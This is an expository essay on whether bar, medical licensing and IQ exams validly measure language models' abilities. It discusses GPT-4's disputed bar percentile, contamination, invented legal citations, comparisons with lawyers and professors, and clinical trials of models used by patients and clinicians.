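Bommarito and Katz first tested GPT-3.5 on the multiple-choice part of the bar exam. In *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022), they reported that it answered 50.3% of questions correctly with their best prompt, where guessing would give 25%, and predicted that a language model would pass that part in the near future. GPT-4 did so within months. Katz, Bommarito and colleagues had early access to GPT-4 from OpenAI and tested it on the whole exam, as they describe in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (2024).

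The multiple-choice part was a full-length practice exam that the NCBE had assembled from past questions. GPT-4 got 75.7% right, ChatGPT 49.2% and the average student about 68%. GPT-4's best subject was contracts (88.1%) and its worst was civil procedure (61.1%), which is also the hardest subject for people. It scored below the student average in torts and constitutional law.

The essays and performance tests came from the July 2022 exam. Katz and colleagues gave the model one sub-question at a time because this produced more detailed answers. Two of the researchers, a tenured law professor and a practising attorney, agreed on marks by comparing the answers with samples of good work from real candidates. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6 on both kinds of task, where 4 is usually a pass. Its worst answers included a miscalculated distribution of a trust's assets and a muddled account of the Rule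 Against Perpetuities, which many law students also struggle with. Marks convert to points in proportion (4.2 is 70% of 6), so GPT-4 received 84 points for the essays and 56 for the performance tests. With 157 for multiple choice, its total was 297, though OpenAI reports 298.

### Where the 90th percentile came from

The NCBE does not publish percentiles for the exam. OpenAI cites official score distributions for most of the other exams in its report but gives no source for this one. Martínez (2023), in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, tried to find the source. The best clue was a footnote in an early draft by Katz and colleagues, which mentions a percentile chart from a recent exam. The best-known charts of this kind came from Illinois, which published them until 2019 for its own, similar exam. On the chart for February 2019, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile.

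GPT-4 apparently scored higher than 90% of people who took the bar exam in February. February is an odd choice for this comparison because most people who take the exam then failed it the previous July, and repeat candidates score much lower than first-time candidates.

Martínez recalculated the percentile for several other groups. For July candidates, he used the equivalent Illinois chart. For first-timers, he had to estimate the distribution. Their official average on the multiple-choice half was 143.8 points, and the NCBE scales the written half to match, so he took 287.6 as the average for the whole exam. He assumed scores follow a normal distribution and worked out its spread from the pass rate in New York. To compare GPT-4 with people who had passed, he removed the part of the distribution below 270.

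| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and performance tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th or 48th | 69th | 15th |

Martínez gives both figures for the whole exam in the last row, and 45 fits his other numbers better. If the average is 287.6 and GPT-4's score of 298 is at the 62nd percentile, the standard deviation is about 34, and roughly 30% of first-timers score below 270. GPT-4 then outscores 32 of every 70 first-timers who score 270 or above, or about 46%. The 15th percentile for written work is probably a little low, because Martínez obtained it by removing everyone who scored below 135 on the written half, including some people who passed because of their multiple-choice scores.

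He also repeated the multiple-choice test and got 75.6%, almost the same as the original figure, but the score depended on the prompt. When he simply asked the model to answer each question, it scored 70.9%, which would put it at the 64th percentile of first-timers. With worked examples and his best settings, it scored 79.5%, which would put it at the 87th. Changing the prompt and settings affected GPT-4's rank more than replacing the February candidates with first-timers did.

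The written score is much less certain. Official graders use detailed guidelines and train by marking thirty essays, without knowing who wrote them, until their marks agree. Katz and colleagues had no such guidelines, and nobody knows what marks their sample answers had received. They did ask other lawyers to mark selected answers, and those lawyers gave equal or higher marks. On the real exam, examiners also rescale the written marks to match the multiple-choice scores, so a raw 4.2 might have earned more or less than 140 points.

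Even experts disagree when they grade legal essays without a guide. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on grading legal answers, reports that when 17 American law professors graded the same essays this way, a single professor's grades had a correlation of only 0.58 with the others', where 1 is perfect agreement. A small grading error could change GPT-4's ranking. Martínez calculates that if its written work deserved nine points less, it would fall to the 24th percentile of first-time test-takers on the written half. Such errors are much less likely to affect whether GPT-4 passed, because it scored 28 points above the most common pass mark.

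### The human yardstick and validity

This dispute is separate from the one about validity. Every row of the table compares the same GPT-4 answers with a different group of test-takers. A sceptic can accept the 90th percentile and still think it is no evidence of a machine's legal skill. The fall to the 62nd need not trouble someone who holds the tracking view, because GPT-4's score is the same either way.

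The gap between the columns matters more for validity than the gap between the rows. Relative to people, GPT-4 did best when it had to choose an answer and worst when it had to write one, and writing is closer to what lawyers do. OpenAI's results show the same pattern on the Graduate Record Examination, a test for applicants to graduate school. GPT-4 scored at about the 99th percentile in the verbal section and the 54th in writing, where it did no better than GPT-3.5.

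Human candidates normally need at least seven years of higher education, including a law degree, before they can sit the bar exam, so a state that licenses someone who scored 270 knows much more about that person than the score. The state can leave many things out of the exam because law school has already taught and tested them. No law school had examined GPT-4, so its score came without this other evidence.

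Katz was less interested in the exam than the publicity suggested. "I don't even really care about the bar exam, per se," he told Wilkins in *How GPT-4 Mastered the Entire Bar Exam, and Why That Matters*. He valued the result because it showed people that a machine could now do some of lawyers' tasks. GPT-4's percentile can't show whether this is true, whichever group of test-takers it is compared with.

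### Contamination

Soon after GPT-4's release, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who write AI Snake Oil, a newsletter on exaggerated claims about AI, objected to the use of such exams. Their article *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* begins with the possibility that OpenAI had tested the model on questions it had seen in training.

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence came from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. Another researcher, Horace He, had found that the model solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor then tried easy problems from different weeks of 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved those from before 5 September but none from after 12 September. When they gave it only the title of a problem, it produced a link to the contest where the problem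 had appeared, although it had no internet access.

A sudden drop like that is hard to explain without memorisation, but the samples were small, and newer problems might have been harder. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) tested this more carefully, using Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023 and mathematical programming puzzles from Project Euler. It counted how often each problem's name appeared on GitHub, where programmers share code, and allowed for the problem's difficulty. GPT-4 did better on problems that appeared more often, but only if they dated from before the training cutoff. If it did better only because popular problems were clearer or easier, the same pattern should have appeared after the cutoff.

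This is strong evidence that memorisation can raise a score, but not that it raised GPT-4's bar exam score. OpenAI's own Codeforces result avoided this problem because OpenAI used recent contests, where GPT-4 scored below the 5th percentile of human contestants. Narayanan and Kapoor treated the bar exam as an exception because the involvement of outside collaborators suggested to them that the exam was new. They were partly right, since the written questions date from ten months after the cutoff, but the multiple-choice questions came from earlier exams and anyone could buy them.

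OpenAI checked for contamination by taking three random strings of 50 characters from each question and searching the training data for exact matches. It found none for the bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor call the method "superficial and sloppy", because it would miss a question whose names and numbers had changed. The check's results on other exams are also hard to interpret. It flagged 39% of the questions on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, yet GPT-4 got 64% of the flagged questions right and 84% of the others. Seeing the flagged questions may not have helped, or they may have been harder. Contamination remains possible for the multiple-choice part of the bar exam, but nobody has shown it, and it could hardly explain GPT-4's scores on the essays.

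*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), which examined the Thai bar exam, avoided both this problem and lenient grading. Three qualified examiners wrote new essay questions on business law, then marked answers from 42 law students and eight language models without knowing that any machine had taken part. The models averaged 13.12 out of 30, which was within the students' range but below the conventional pass mark of 15. They included freely downloadable models as well as leading commercial ones, so the average understates how well the best ones did. The examiners disagreed sharply about answers that reached the right conclusion but left out the decisive section of the statute. Two of them gave such answers 6 to 8 marks out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2.

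### Knowledge of law and the skills of practice

Narayanan and Kapoor thought their other objection was more fundamental. Even if a model has never seen a particular question, it has seen many like it, so it can "get away with a much shallower level of reasoning" than a person would need. Bar exams make this worse because they overemphasize subject knowledge, where language models are strongest, and underemphasize the skills lawyers use in practice, which are harder to test. The invented machine with average skill and enormous recall would do well on such an exam for the same reason. They expected a model to have trouble when a lawyer asked about a new technology or judicial decision, because it would have little to draw on.

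If GPT-4 was relying mainly on stored law, it should have struggled on the exam's performance tests, where a booklet supplies the relevant law, which may contradict the real law. Katz and colleagues expected it to struggle, but it averaged 4.2, the same as on the essays, and mostly avoided citing outside law. This is limited evidence, because there were only two performance tasks and the same two people marked them and the essays, but it counts against the view that GPT-4 was merely reciting.

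Narayanan and Kapoor thought it misguided to compare professionals with bots at all, even on a better exam, and said the idea of ChatGPT replacing professionals remained far-fetched. They wanted researchers to study professionals who use the tools in their own work, starting with qualitative studies because nobody yet knew what to measure. In law, researchers have since compared professionals with bots and also studied professionals who use them.

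### Invented cases in court

The most conspicuous failure came within months. In June 2023, a federal court in New York ruled in *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a lawyer had relied on ChatGPT. Charlotin's database of court decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists ten fabricated cases in its entry on *Mata*.

The database has grown quickly from the 116 cases it held in May 2025 (Willison, 2025). By that December it held about 712, some 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). On 10 October 2026 it held 2,184 cases, including 1,492 American ones, according to Vaquill.

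These figures are not error rates, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI over the same period, and that number has surely risen. The database also includes people who represented themselves, whom the analyst at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society had to remove to study lawyers. The *Mata* entry does not identify the model behind ChatGPT, so the case cannot be counted against GPT-4 in particular.

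UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that puts the hallucination rate of specialist legal research tools at 17% to 33%. These tools look up legal sources before they answer, so access to real sources did not by itself prevent hallucinations, though the tools are older than the best current ones.

The bar exam could not have revealed this weakness, because candidates sit it without books and a multiple-choice answer needs no citation. Examiners had little reason to check whether candidates would invent precedents and submit them to a judge, since people who have been through law school hardly ever do. Davis warned about this kind of gap. Katz and colleagues themselves warned that GPT-4 might invent sources and recommended that a person check its work.

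### Comparisons with lawyers and law professors

In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI published *VLAIR*, which compared AI products with lawyers on legal research, the kind of work in which the invented citations had appeared. Law firms supplied 200 questions typical of private practice, with reference answers. Three specialist legal products and ChatGPT answered them in July 2025. Lawyers from an American firm also answered them, and had two weeks and could use any resource except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians marked each answer without knowing who had produced it. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40% and presentation for 10%.

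The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the products averaged 80% and the lawyers 71%, according to Legaltech Monitor. The products' average score was higher than the lawyers' on 150 of the questions, by an average of 31 points. On the questions where the lawyers scored higher, they led by an average of 9 points.

The individual questions are more informative than the averages. One was about a California law on a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed "broker". The lawyers recognised that the question was about selling securities and got full marks. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, and some lost marks because they took it to be about real estate. Another question asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has authority over nonprofit organisations. The lawyers gave a brief answer that left out the exceptions and scored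 18%, while every AI product scored at least 80%.

Vals AI suggests that the lawyers lost marks partly because they wrote concisely, as clients may prefer, while the graders checked for everything in the reference answer. Companies could also withdraw before publication, and one, vLex, did. Both probably make the AI look somewhat better relative to the lawyers. Even so, the lawyers no longer lead on most ordinary research questions, including when citing real sources counts for 40% of the mark.

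*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders et al., 2026) compared AI systems with a more demanding group, sixteen professors of contract law from fourteen American law schools. The professors wrote questions of the kind first-year students ask in office hours, and the researchers chose 40. The professors answered some of them, as did two Google systems from August 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, and NotebookLM with access to the casebook that all the professors used. The professors then judged 2,918 unlabelled pairs of answers, choosing the one they would rather give to a student.

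The professors chose the AI answer about 75% of the time, and every one of them preferred it in at least 56% of comparisons. They marked 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful to a student's learning, compared with 12.1% of their colleagues' answers. The share of a professor's own answers marked harmful ranged from 1% to almost 40%, and the best professors did about as well as the AI.

Gemini won 77% of comparisons on recalling cases and statutes and 74% on hypothetical situations, which required applying the law to invented facts. The drop should have been larger if, as some claim, language models do well mainly because they know a lot. Longer answers tended to win, but the AI systems won more often than length and other features of style could explain. In a further comparison with a language model as the judge, newer systems such as Claude Opus 4.7 did better still. The comparisons covered only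 short answers for students, though, and didn't test other skills needed to advise a client, such as checking the facts of a messy case or deciding what to ask next.

### Randomised trials with law students

Two trials come closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor asked for, although the participants were advanced law students, not practising lawyers. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned students to work on legal tasks with o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, with Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources, or without AI. Both tools significantly improved the quality of the students' work and raised productivity in five of six tasks, with significant gains of between 50% and 130%. Students with Vincent AI introduced no more invented material than students without AI.

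Schwarcz and colleagues say the improvement in quality contrasts markedly with earlier research, in which GPT-4 made people faster but did not bring the same gains in quality. This is the most useful comparison for judging the 2023 exam result because it concerns the model that took the exam. GPT-4 passed the bar by a comfortable margin but helped people doing legal work much less than its successors did.

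Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a second trial, with about 100 students, by Schwarcz and three other professors. Students first combined several legal sources into a summary, and those who had AI did this 50% to 70% better and more quickly. All the students then applied the law to a client's problem without AI, and the group that had used it earlier still did better. Finally, everyone revised a memo with AI. Students with weak drafts often improved them, but some with strong drafts made them worse.

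An exam taken by a model alone could not have predicted that last result, because it depends on how good the person's own draft was and whether the person could tell a good suggestion from a bad one. An employer deciding whether to give the tool to its best lawyers needs this kind of evidence more than it needs the model's score.

### Whether later success vindicates the exam

GPT-4's bar exam result in 2023 seemed to show that a machine could do legal work as well as people, and by 2025 machines were outscoring lawyers on research questions. But the results from 2025 and 2026 come from other systems, and would be the same if GPT-4 had failed the exam. They are therefore not evidence of whether GPT-4's score was a good measure of what GPT-4 could do.

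The later systems also differ from GPT-4 in ways that matter for legal work. Vincent AI retrieves sources, o1-preview works through a problem before answering, and the ChatGPT that Vals AI tested searched the web by default. The bar exam barely tests finding and checking legal authorities. The simplest explanation of these results is that GPT-4 lacked much of what legal work requires, and that developers have since added a good part of it.

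The critics were also only partly right. Narayanan and Kapoor were correct that GPT-4's score was weak evidence of how it would do in practice. They explained that a model could pass with shallow reasoning and would struggle with unfamiliar facts. That explanation fits current systems much less well, because law professors often prefer these systems' answers about hypothetical cases.

Bar exam scores tracked a real improvement in OpenAI's models, at least when the differences between models were large. Across seven models, multiple-choice scores ranged from 8.5% to 75.7%, with GPT-4 the highest. Lawyers who read the essays could also see why GPT-4 deserved more marks than ChatGPT. GPT-4 identified the rules that applied and connected them to the facts, while ChatGPT brought in irrelevant rules. But almost any difficult exam would have ranked these models in much the same order. To show that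 the bar exam tracks legal skill in particular, researchers would have to give many models both the exam and a set of real legal tasks, and find that bar scores predict performance on those tasks better than, say, chemistry scores do.

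## Medical licensing exams and clinical use

Medicine offers better evidence than law on whether an exam score carries over to practice. Hospitals record what doctors decided for each patient, so researchers can test the same model on both exam questions and real cases. Researchers have also run trials in which patients, students and clinicians worked with language models.

### What a pass certifies

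The US Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) has three parts, called steps. Step 1 covers basic science, and Steps 2 and 3 cover its use in patient care, according to *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (2025). A typical question gives a vignette, a short account of a patient's history, symptoms and test results, and asks for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step. Candidates usually take the first two steps at medical school and the third after starting work as junior doctors.

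*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) describes the USMLE as a check on the baseline knowledge a doctor needs before practising. Examiners have refined it over decades by observing people, and researchers have compared its scores with doctors' later professional success. But the doctors in such studies had also spent years on wards, where senior colleagues watched them question and examine patients and notice when someone was getting worse. As with the bar exam, a licensing board relies on a passing score together with this training, which a language model has not had.

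Written exams omit parts of clinical work such as history-taking, in which the doctor questions the patient. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, doctors had reached the diagnosis they would finally accept once they had read the referral letter and taken the history. Much of the work of diagnosis is therefore getting the relevant information from the patient, and whoever writes an exam vignette has already done that work for the test-taker.

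### Scores near the ceiling

MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from the USMLE, is the benchmark researchers use most often for medical language models. A pass is about 60%. *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (Liévin, Hother and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on it. GPT-4 scored 71% when Alaa and colleagues tested it. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2026) found a median score of 86% across 16 later models. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that four leading models of 2025 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's national medical exam.

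The differences among those four were not statistically significant, so even a defender of the tracking view needs a different test to rank current models. Pan and colleagues also tested models on 192 open-ended health questions, using marking criteria written by doctors. The best model, o3, met only 42% of the standard, and the models ranked in a very different order.

### Checking the exam against hospital records

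Alaa and colleagues argue that researchers should validate a medical benchmark before using it to evaluate models. They looked at the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years and found that 60% used benchmarks made from medical exams, while the other 40% used hospital data. They say medicine is a good place to start because hospital records show how doctors applied the knowledge that a benchmark is meant to test.

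To show that this was feasible, they took MedQA questions whose correct answer was a drug or a diagnosis and translated each answer into a standard medical code. For each question, they then searched the records of a large academic medical centre for ten clinical notes with the same drug or diagnosis under "Assessment and Plan", the part where the doctor records a decision. This gave each exam question ten real cases that called for the same knowledge. They compared each model's accuracy on the questions with its accuracy on the cases. They also calculated α, a model's accuracy on the cases whose matching question it had answered correctly.

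The first three columns of figures below are theirs. The last is calculated from them, assuming every question counts equally, and rounding makes it uncertain by a few points.

| Model | MedQA | All matched cases | Cases whose question it got right (α) | Cases whose question it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
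| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

Alaa and colleagues stress that α is only slightly higher, by 1 to 14 points, than a model's accuracy on all the cases. α would be 100% if a right answer in the exam guaranteed a right decision about a patient. They conclude that a correct exam answer does not strongly predict success on similar patients.

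That comparison makes the exam look weaker than it is, because the figure for all cases includes the cases that α describes. JSL MedLlama, for example, answered 61% of the questions correctly and got 49% of the cases associated with those questions right. To average 37% overall, it must have got only about 18% of the remaining cases right. For five of the seven models, the gap between the last two columns is at least 17 points. Some of the gap may exist because common conditions are easier in both settings, but an exam answer does seem to be some indication of how the same model will handle a patient's notes.

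The total scores are much less informative. Llama 3 had the second-lowest exam score but the best results on real cases, while PMY MedLlama had the highest exam score and was about average on the cases. Across the seven models, the correlation between exam scores and case results is about −0.06. Without GPT-4, which often gave no answer when given real notes, the correlation is still only about 0.18. Seven models are too few for a precise estimate, but these figures don't support choosing a model for a hospital by its exam score.

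The two results are compatible. A model's correct exam answers may well show which facts it has stored, while its average on real cases depends more on whether it can find the relevant facts in a long, untidy note and whether it commits to an answer. Alaa and colleagues found that real notes mention far more medical concepts than MedQA's vignettes, and that MedQA has too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment. Real cases also come without answer options, and every model's exam accuracy fell when questions had more options.

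Alaa and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept and admit that matching questions to patients by the correct answer may be a poor measure of similarity. A question and a patient can involve the same drug but have little else in common. The method also treats doctors' recorded decisions as correct, though some were presumably mistakes.

Alaa and colleagues hope that many hospitals will run such checks on their own records and publish only the results, so that no patient data has to leave the hospital. A leaderboard would then rank the benchmarks themselves. Some critics would rather do without benchmarks, because medicine changes, because what matters is the effect on doctors' decisions, or because simulated conversations are more realistic. Alaa and colleagues answer that a simulation is also a constructed test that needs validating, and that few researchers can install a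 model in a hospital to study its effects.

### Changing the questions

Researchers have also changed exam questions slightly to find out how models arrive at their scores. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician reviewed the altered questions and kept the 68 for which this was the right choice. Six models answered both versions. Bedi and colleagues reasoned that a model should do equally well on both if it works through the medicine, but worse on the altered version if it relies on recognising familiar answers.

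All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84% and o3-mini from 96% to 79%. Both are reasoning models, like o1-preview. Three standard models lost between 26 and 37 points, and Llama 3.3 fell from 81% to 43%, well below the pass mark.

These results are good evidence that the older models earned some of their marks by recognising the expected answer. It is hard to say how many, because Bedi and colleagues did not test any people. Removing the right option makes a question harder for anyone, because the candidate has to be confident that every remaining option is wrong, rather than just prefer one option to the others. A fair measure of the effect specific to the models would subtract the marks that medical students lose on the same questions from the marks that the models lose.

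Pan and colleagues had an automated attacker rewrite questions that a model had first answered correctly, adding distractions and misleading cues over up to five rounds. The median model eventually got 94% of these questions wrong. This figure measures how easily a persistent attacker can mislead a model, not how often the model errs in ordinary use. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) reports that models with high scores often failed after milder changes, such as reordering the answer options.

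A dispute from 2026 shows how much the form of a question can matter. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI had launched that January, on triage, or judging how urgent a case is. They wrote 60 vignettes, varied details such as the patient's race and sex to get 960 answers, and required the system to choose one of four levels of urgency. In 52% of its answers about clear emergencies, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. That figure comes from four vignettes about two conditions, a severe asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The system made no such errors on four textbook emergencies, including stroke.

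Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, suspected that the exam-like format was partly to blame, because the system had to answer with a single letter and could not ask questions. They could not test ChatGPT Health, so they used other leading models. On their own version of the asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the emergency department in none of 25 attempts when it had to give a letter and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. The letter requirement looks like a clear case of an auxiliary demand.

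But with the original vignettes, the effect reversed. On the four emergencies, models' answers were scored as not urgent enough 17% of the time in the original format and 50% of the time in free text. All of the free-text answers scored this way had told the patient to be seen the same day, which the markers placed in the 24-to-48-hour category. The score therefore depended on how the markers converted prose into a letter as well as on the advice. More recent models may also be better. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a test on respiratory problems, ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency in 7 of 150 answers, though 4 of those 7 concerned the 50 high-risk cases.

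### Members of the public with a chatbot

None of these tests involved a patient. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of American adults said they had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. These users have to decide for themselves what to tell the chatbot and how to interpret its reply.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied this in a randomised trial at Oxford. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill at home and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine themselves in one or two of the scenarios, say what they would do and name the conditions they had considered.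 They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would at home, which mostly meant an internet search or their own knowledge.

When the models were given the full scenarios directly, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group did significantly better than these users, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. Their users did so in less than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group.

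Bean and colleagues found that GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of its answers to the full scenarios, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants, a drop of about 29 points. The rate fell by at least another 31 points in participants' final answers.

The first loss came partly from what people left out. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. The models also responded inconsistently. Two participants described nearly the same symptoms of a bleed around the brain, and the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the other to seek emergency care. The second participant had written that the headache was the worst ever and had come on suddenly, according to The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026).

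Participants also lost correct answers when choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

To test whether an exam could have predicted the trial's results, Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the scenarios. The models usually passed, but their scores on a topic were largely unrelated to how well people did with them on the matching scenario. On some topics, a model scored above 80% on the questions while people using it scored below 20% on the scenario.

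The participants were not really ill, and the models date from 2024. Newer models may explain themselves better or ask more questions. The models were also part of the problem. Even with a complete account of the case, they were right about how urgently someone needed help 56.3% of the time, and they were much better at naming the disease.

### A system that asks the questions

Doctors ask for facts that patients don't volunteer, and a chatbot can do the same. Google built AMIE, a system based on its Gemini 2.5 models, to interview patients. AMIE keeps a running list of possible diagnoses and missing information, and uses it to choose its next question. Before suggesting any diagnosis, it summarises the patient's story so that the patient can correct it.

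Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, had the AI system AMIE interview 100 real patients in the days before urgent appointments at a Boston clinic. A doctor watched every conversation and never had to stop one. Eight weeks later, the researchers looked up each patient's final diagnosis, which had been on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in 90% of cases and among its top three in 75%. Assessors who did not know which plans came from AMIE found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in their lists of diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of their treatment plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective.

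This is a far better result than Oxford's, though the two are not directly comparable. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the AMIE study excluded mental health complaints and had no control group. The clinicians also received AMIE's list before they saw the patient, so it may have influenced some of the diagnoses later counted as correct. Still, AMIE ran on a general-purpose model with no extra medical training. Its developers had added a method of interviewing, which a multiple-choice exam does not test.

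Models without such help are weaker at this stage. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult cases of blood cancer, in which they had to request information one item at a time. They averaged 66.6% on the diagnosis but only 43.6% on weighing it against the alternatives. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in 21 models. An exam question that asks for the single best answer gives little credit for a good list of alternatives, although a doctor needs that list to decide which test to order next.

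### Clinicians with a model

People with medical training sometimes get more out of a model than the public does. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which language models improved the students' diagnostic reasoning.

Qualified doctors gained little from GPT-4 in an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues. Fifty physicians worked through written cases, half of them with the model. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it. In another trial, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients, and GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points, according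 to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case when using it.

The largest trial so far, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured patient outcomes at 16 Kenyan clinics where clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, see most patients. It randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without a tool that reads their notes as they type and warns of possible mistakes. One officer told WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that the tool had helped her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed.

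The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After allowing for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Failures were rarer than expected, which made a modest benefit hard to detect. But when experts reviewed 2,000 visits, they found that officers with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis, and a similar advantage for treatment plans.

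The experts also examined 1,000 cases in which the tool had issued its most serious warning. They rated about 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. The experts thought the officers' decision about how far to follow the advice was unjustified in 71.6% of cases. As in the Oxford study, users did not follow much of the model's good advice, even though these users were trained and the advice appeared without their asking.

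### Medical knowledge and the inference to practice

A defender of the tracking view can accept all these results. The Oxford models had the medical knowledge, since they named a relevant condition almost every time they were given a full scenario. An exam that a model sits alone can measure only that knowledge, not what people achieve when they use the model. On this reading, the USMLE may be a reasonable test of medical knowledge in machines, apart from the marks that come from recognising answers, and the mistake is to treat it as a measure of anything else. What users achieve also depends on who they are. Language models left the public no better off in one trial but improved medical students' diagnostic reasoning in another, and no single score could track both outcomes.

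Sceptics can reply that the USMLE would get little attention if it measured only knowledge. It has authority because passing it helps people qualify to practise medicine, and a developer who announces that a model passed invites the public to infer that the model is ready to practise too. On Kane's account of validity, that interpretation of the score needs defending, and the trials offer little support for it. The narrower claim that the model knows a great deal of medicine is sound, but any good set of medical questions would support it as well as a licensing exam does.

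The sceptics have the stronger argument about the publicity, but the evidence gives less support to their case against *human* exams in particular, because a test designed for machines failed in the same way. Bean and colleagues repeated their trial with a language model playing each patient, a method that AI researchers had developed to make their tests more realistic. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants, and their success on a scenario was unrelated to how real people did on it. Both the exam and the simulation left out the human user. Bean and colleagues recommend that developers test their systems with real people before offering them to patients.

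## IQ tests and analogy puzzles

Bar and medical licensing exams are each meant to test fitness for one profession. People draw much broader conclusions from IQ tests, such as how well someone is likely to learn at school or do a job they have never tried. Whether a machine's IQ score supports the same conclusions depends on why IQ scores predict so much in people.

### The general factor in people

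People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have as little in common as defining words and completing patterns of shapes. Psychologists summarise these correlations with a *general factor*, usually written g. In the simplest model, a person's standardised score on a test is

score = λ × g + s

Here λ is the test's loading, which is how strongly its scores reflect g, and s is the part of the score specific to that test, including luck. If the specific parts of two tests are unrelated, the tests correlate at the product of their loadings. For example, tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 correlate at 0.56.

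Researchers often report the share of variation in test scores that the general factor accounts for. If ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.4, the weighted total that captures the most variation accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.4) / 10, or 46%, of it. In human samples the share is typically 40% to 50%, according to Ilić and Gignac in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023).

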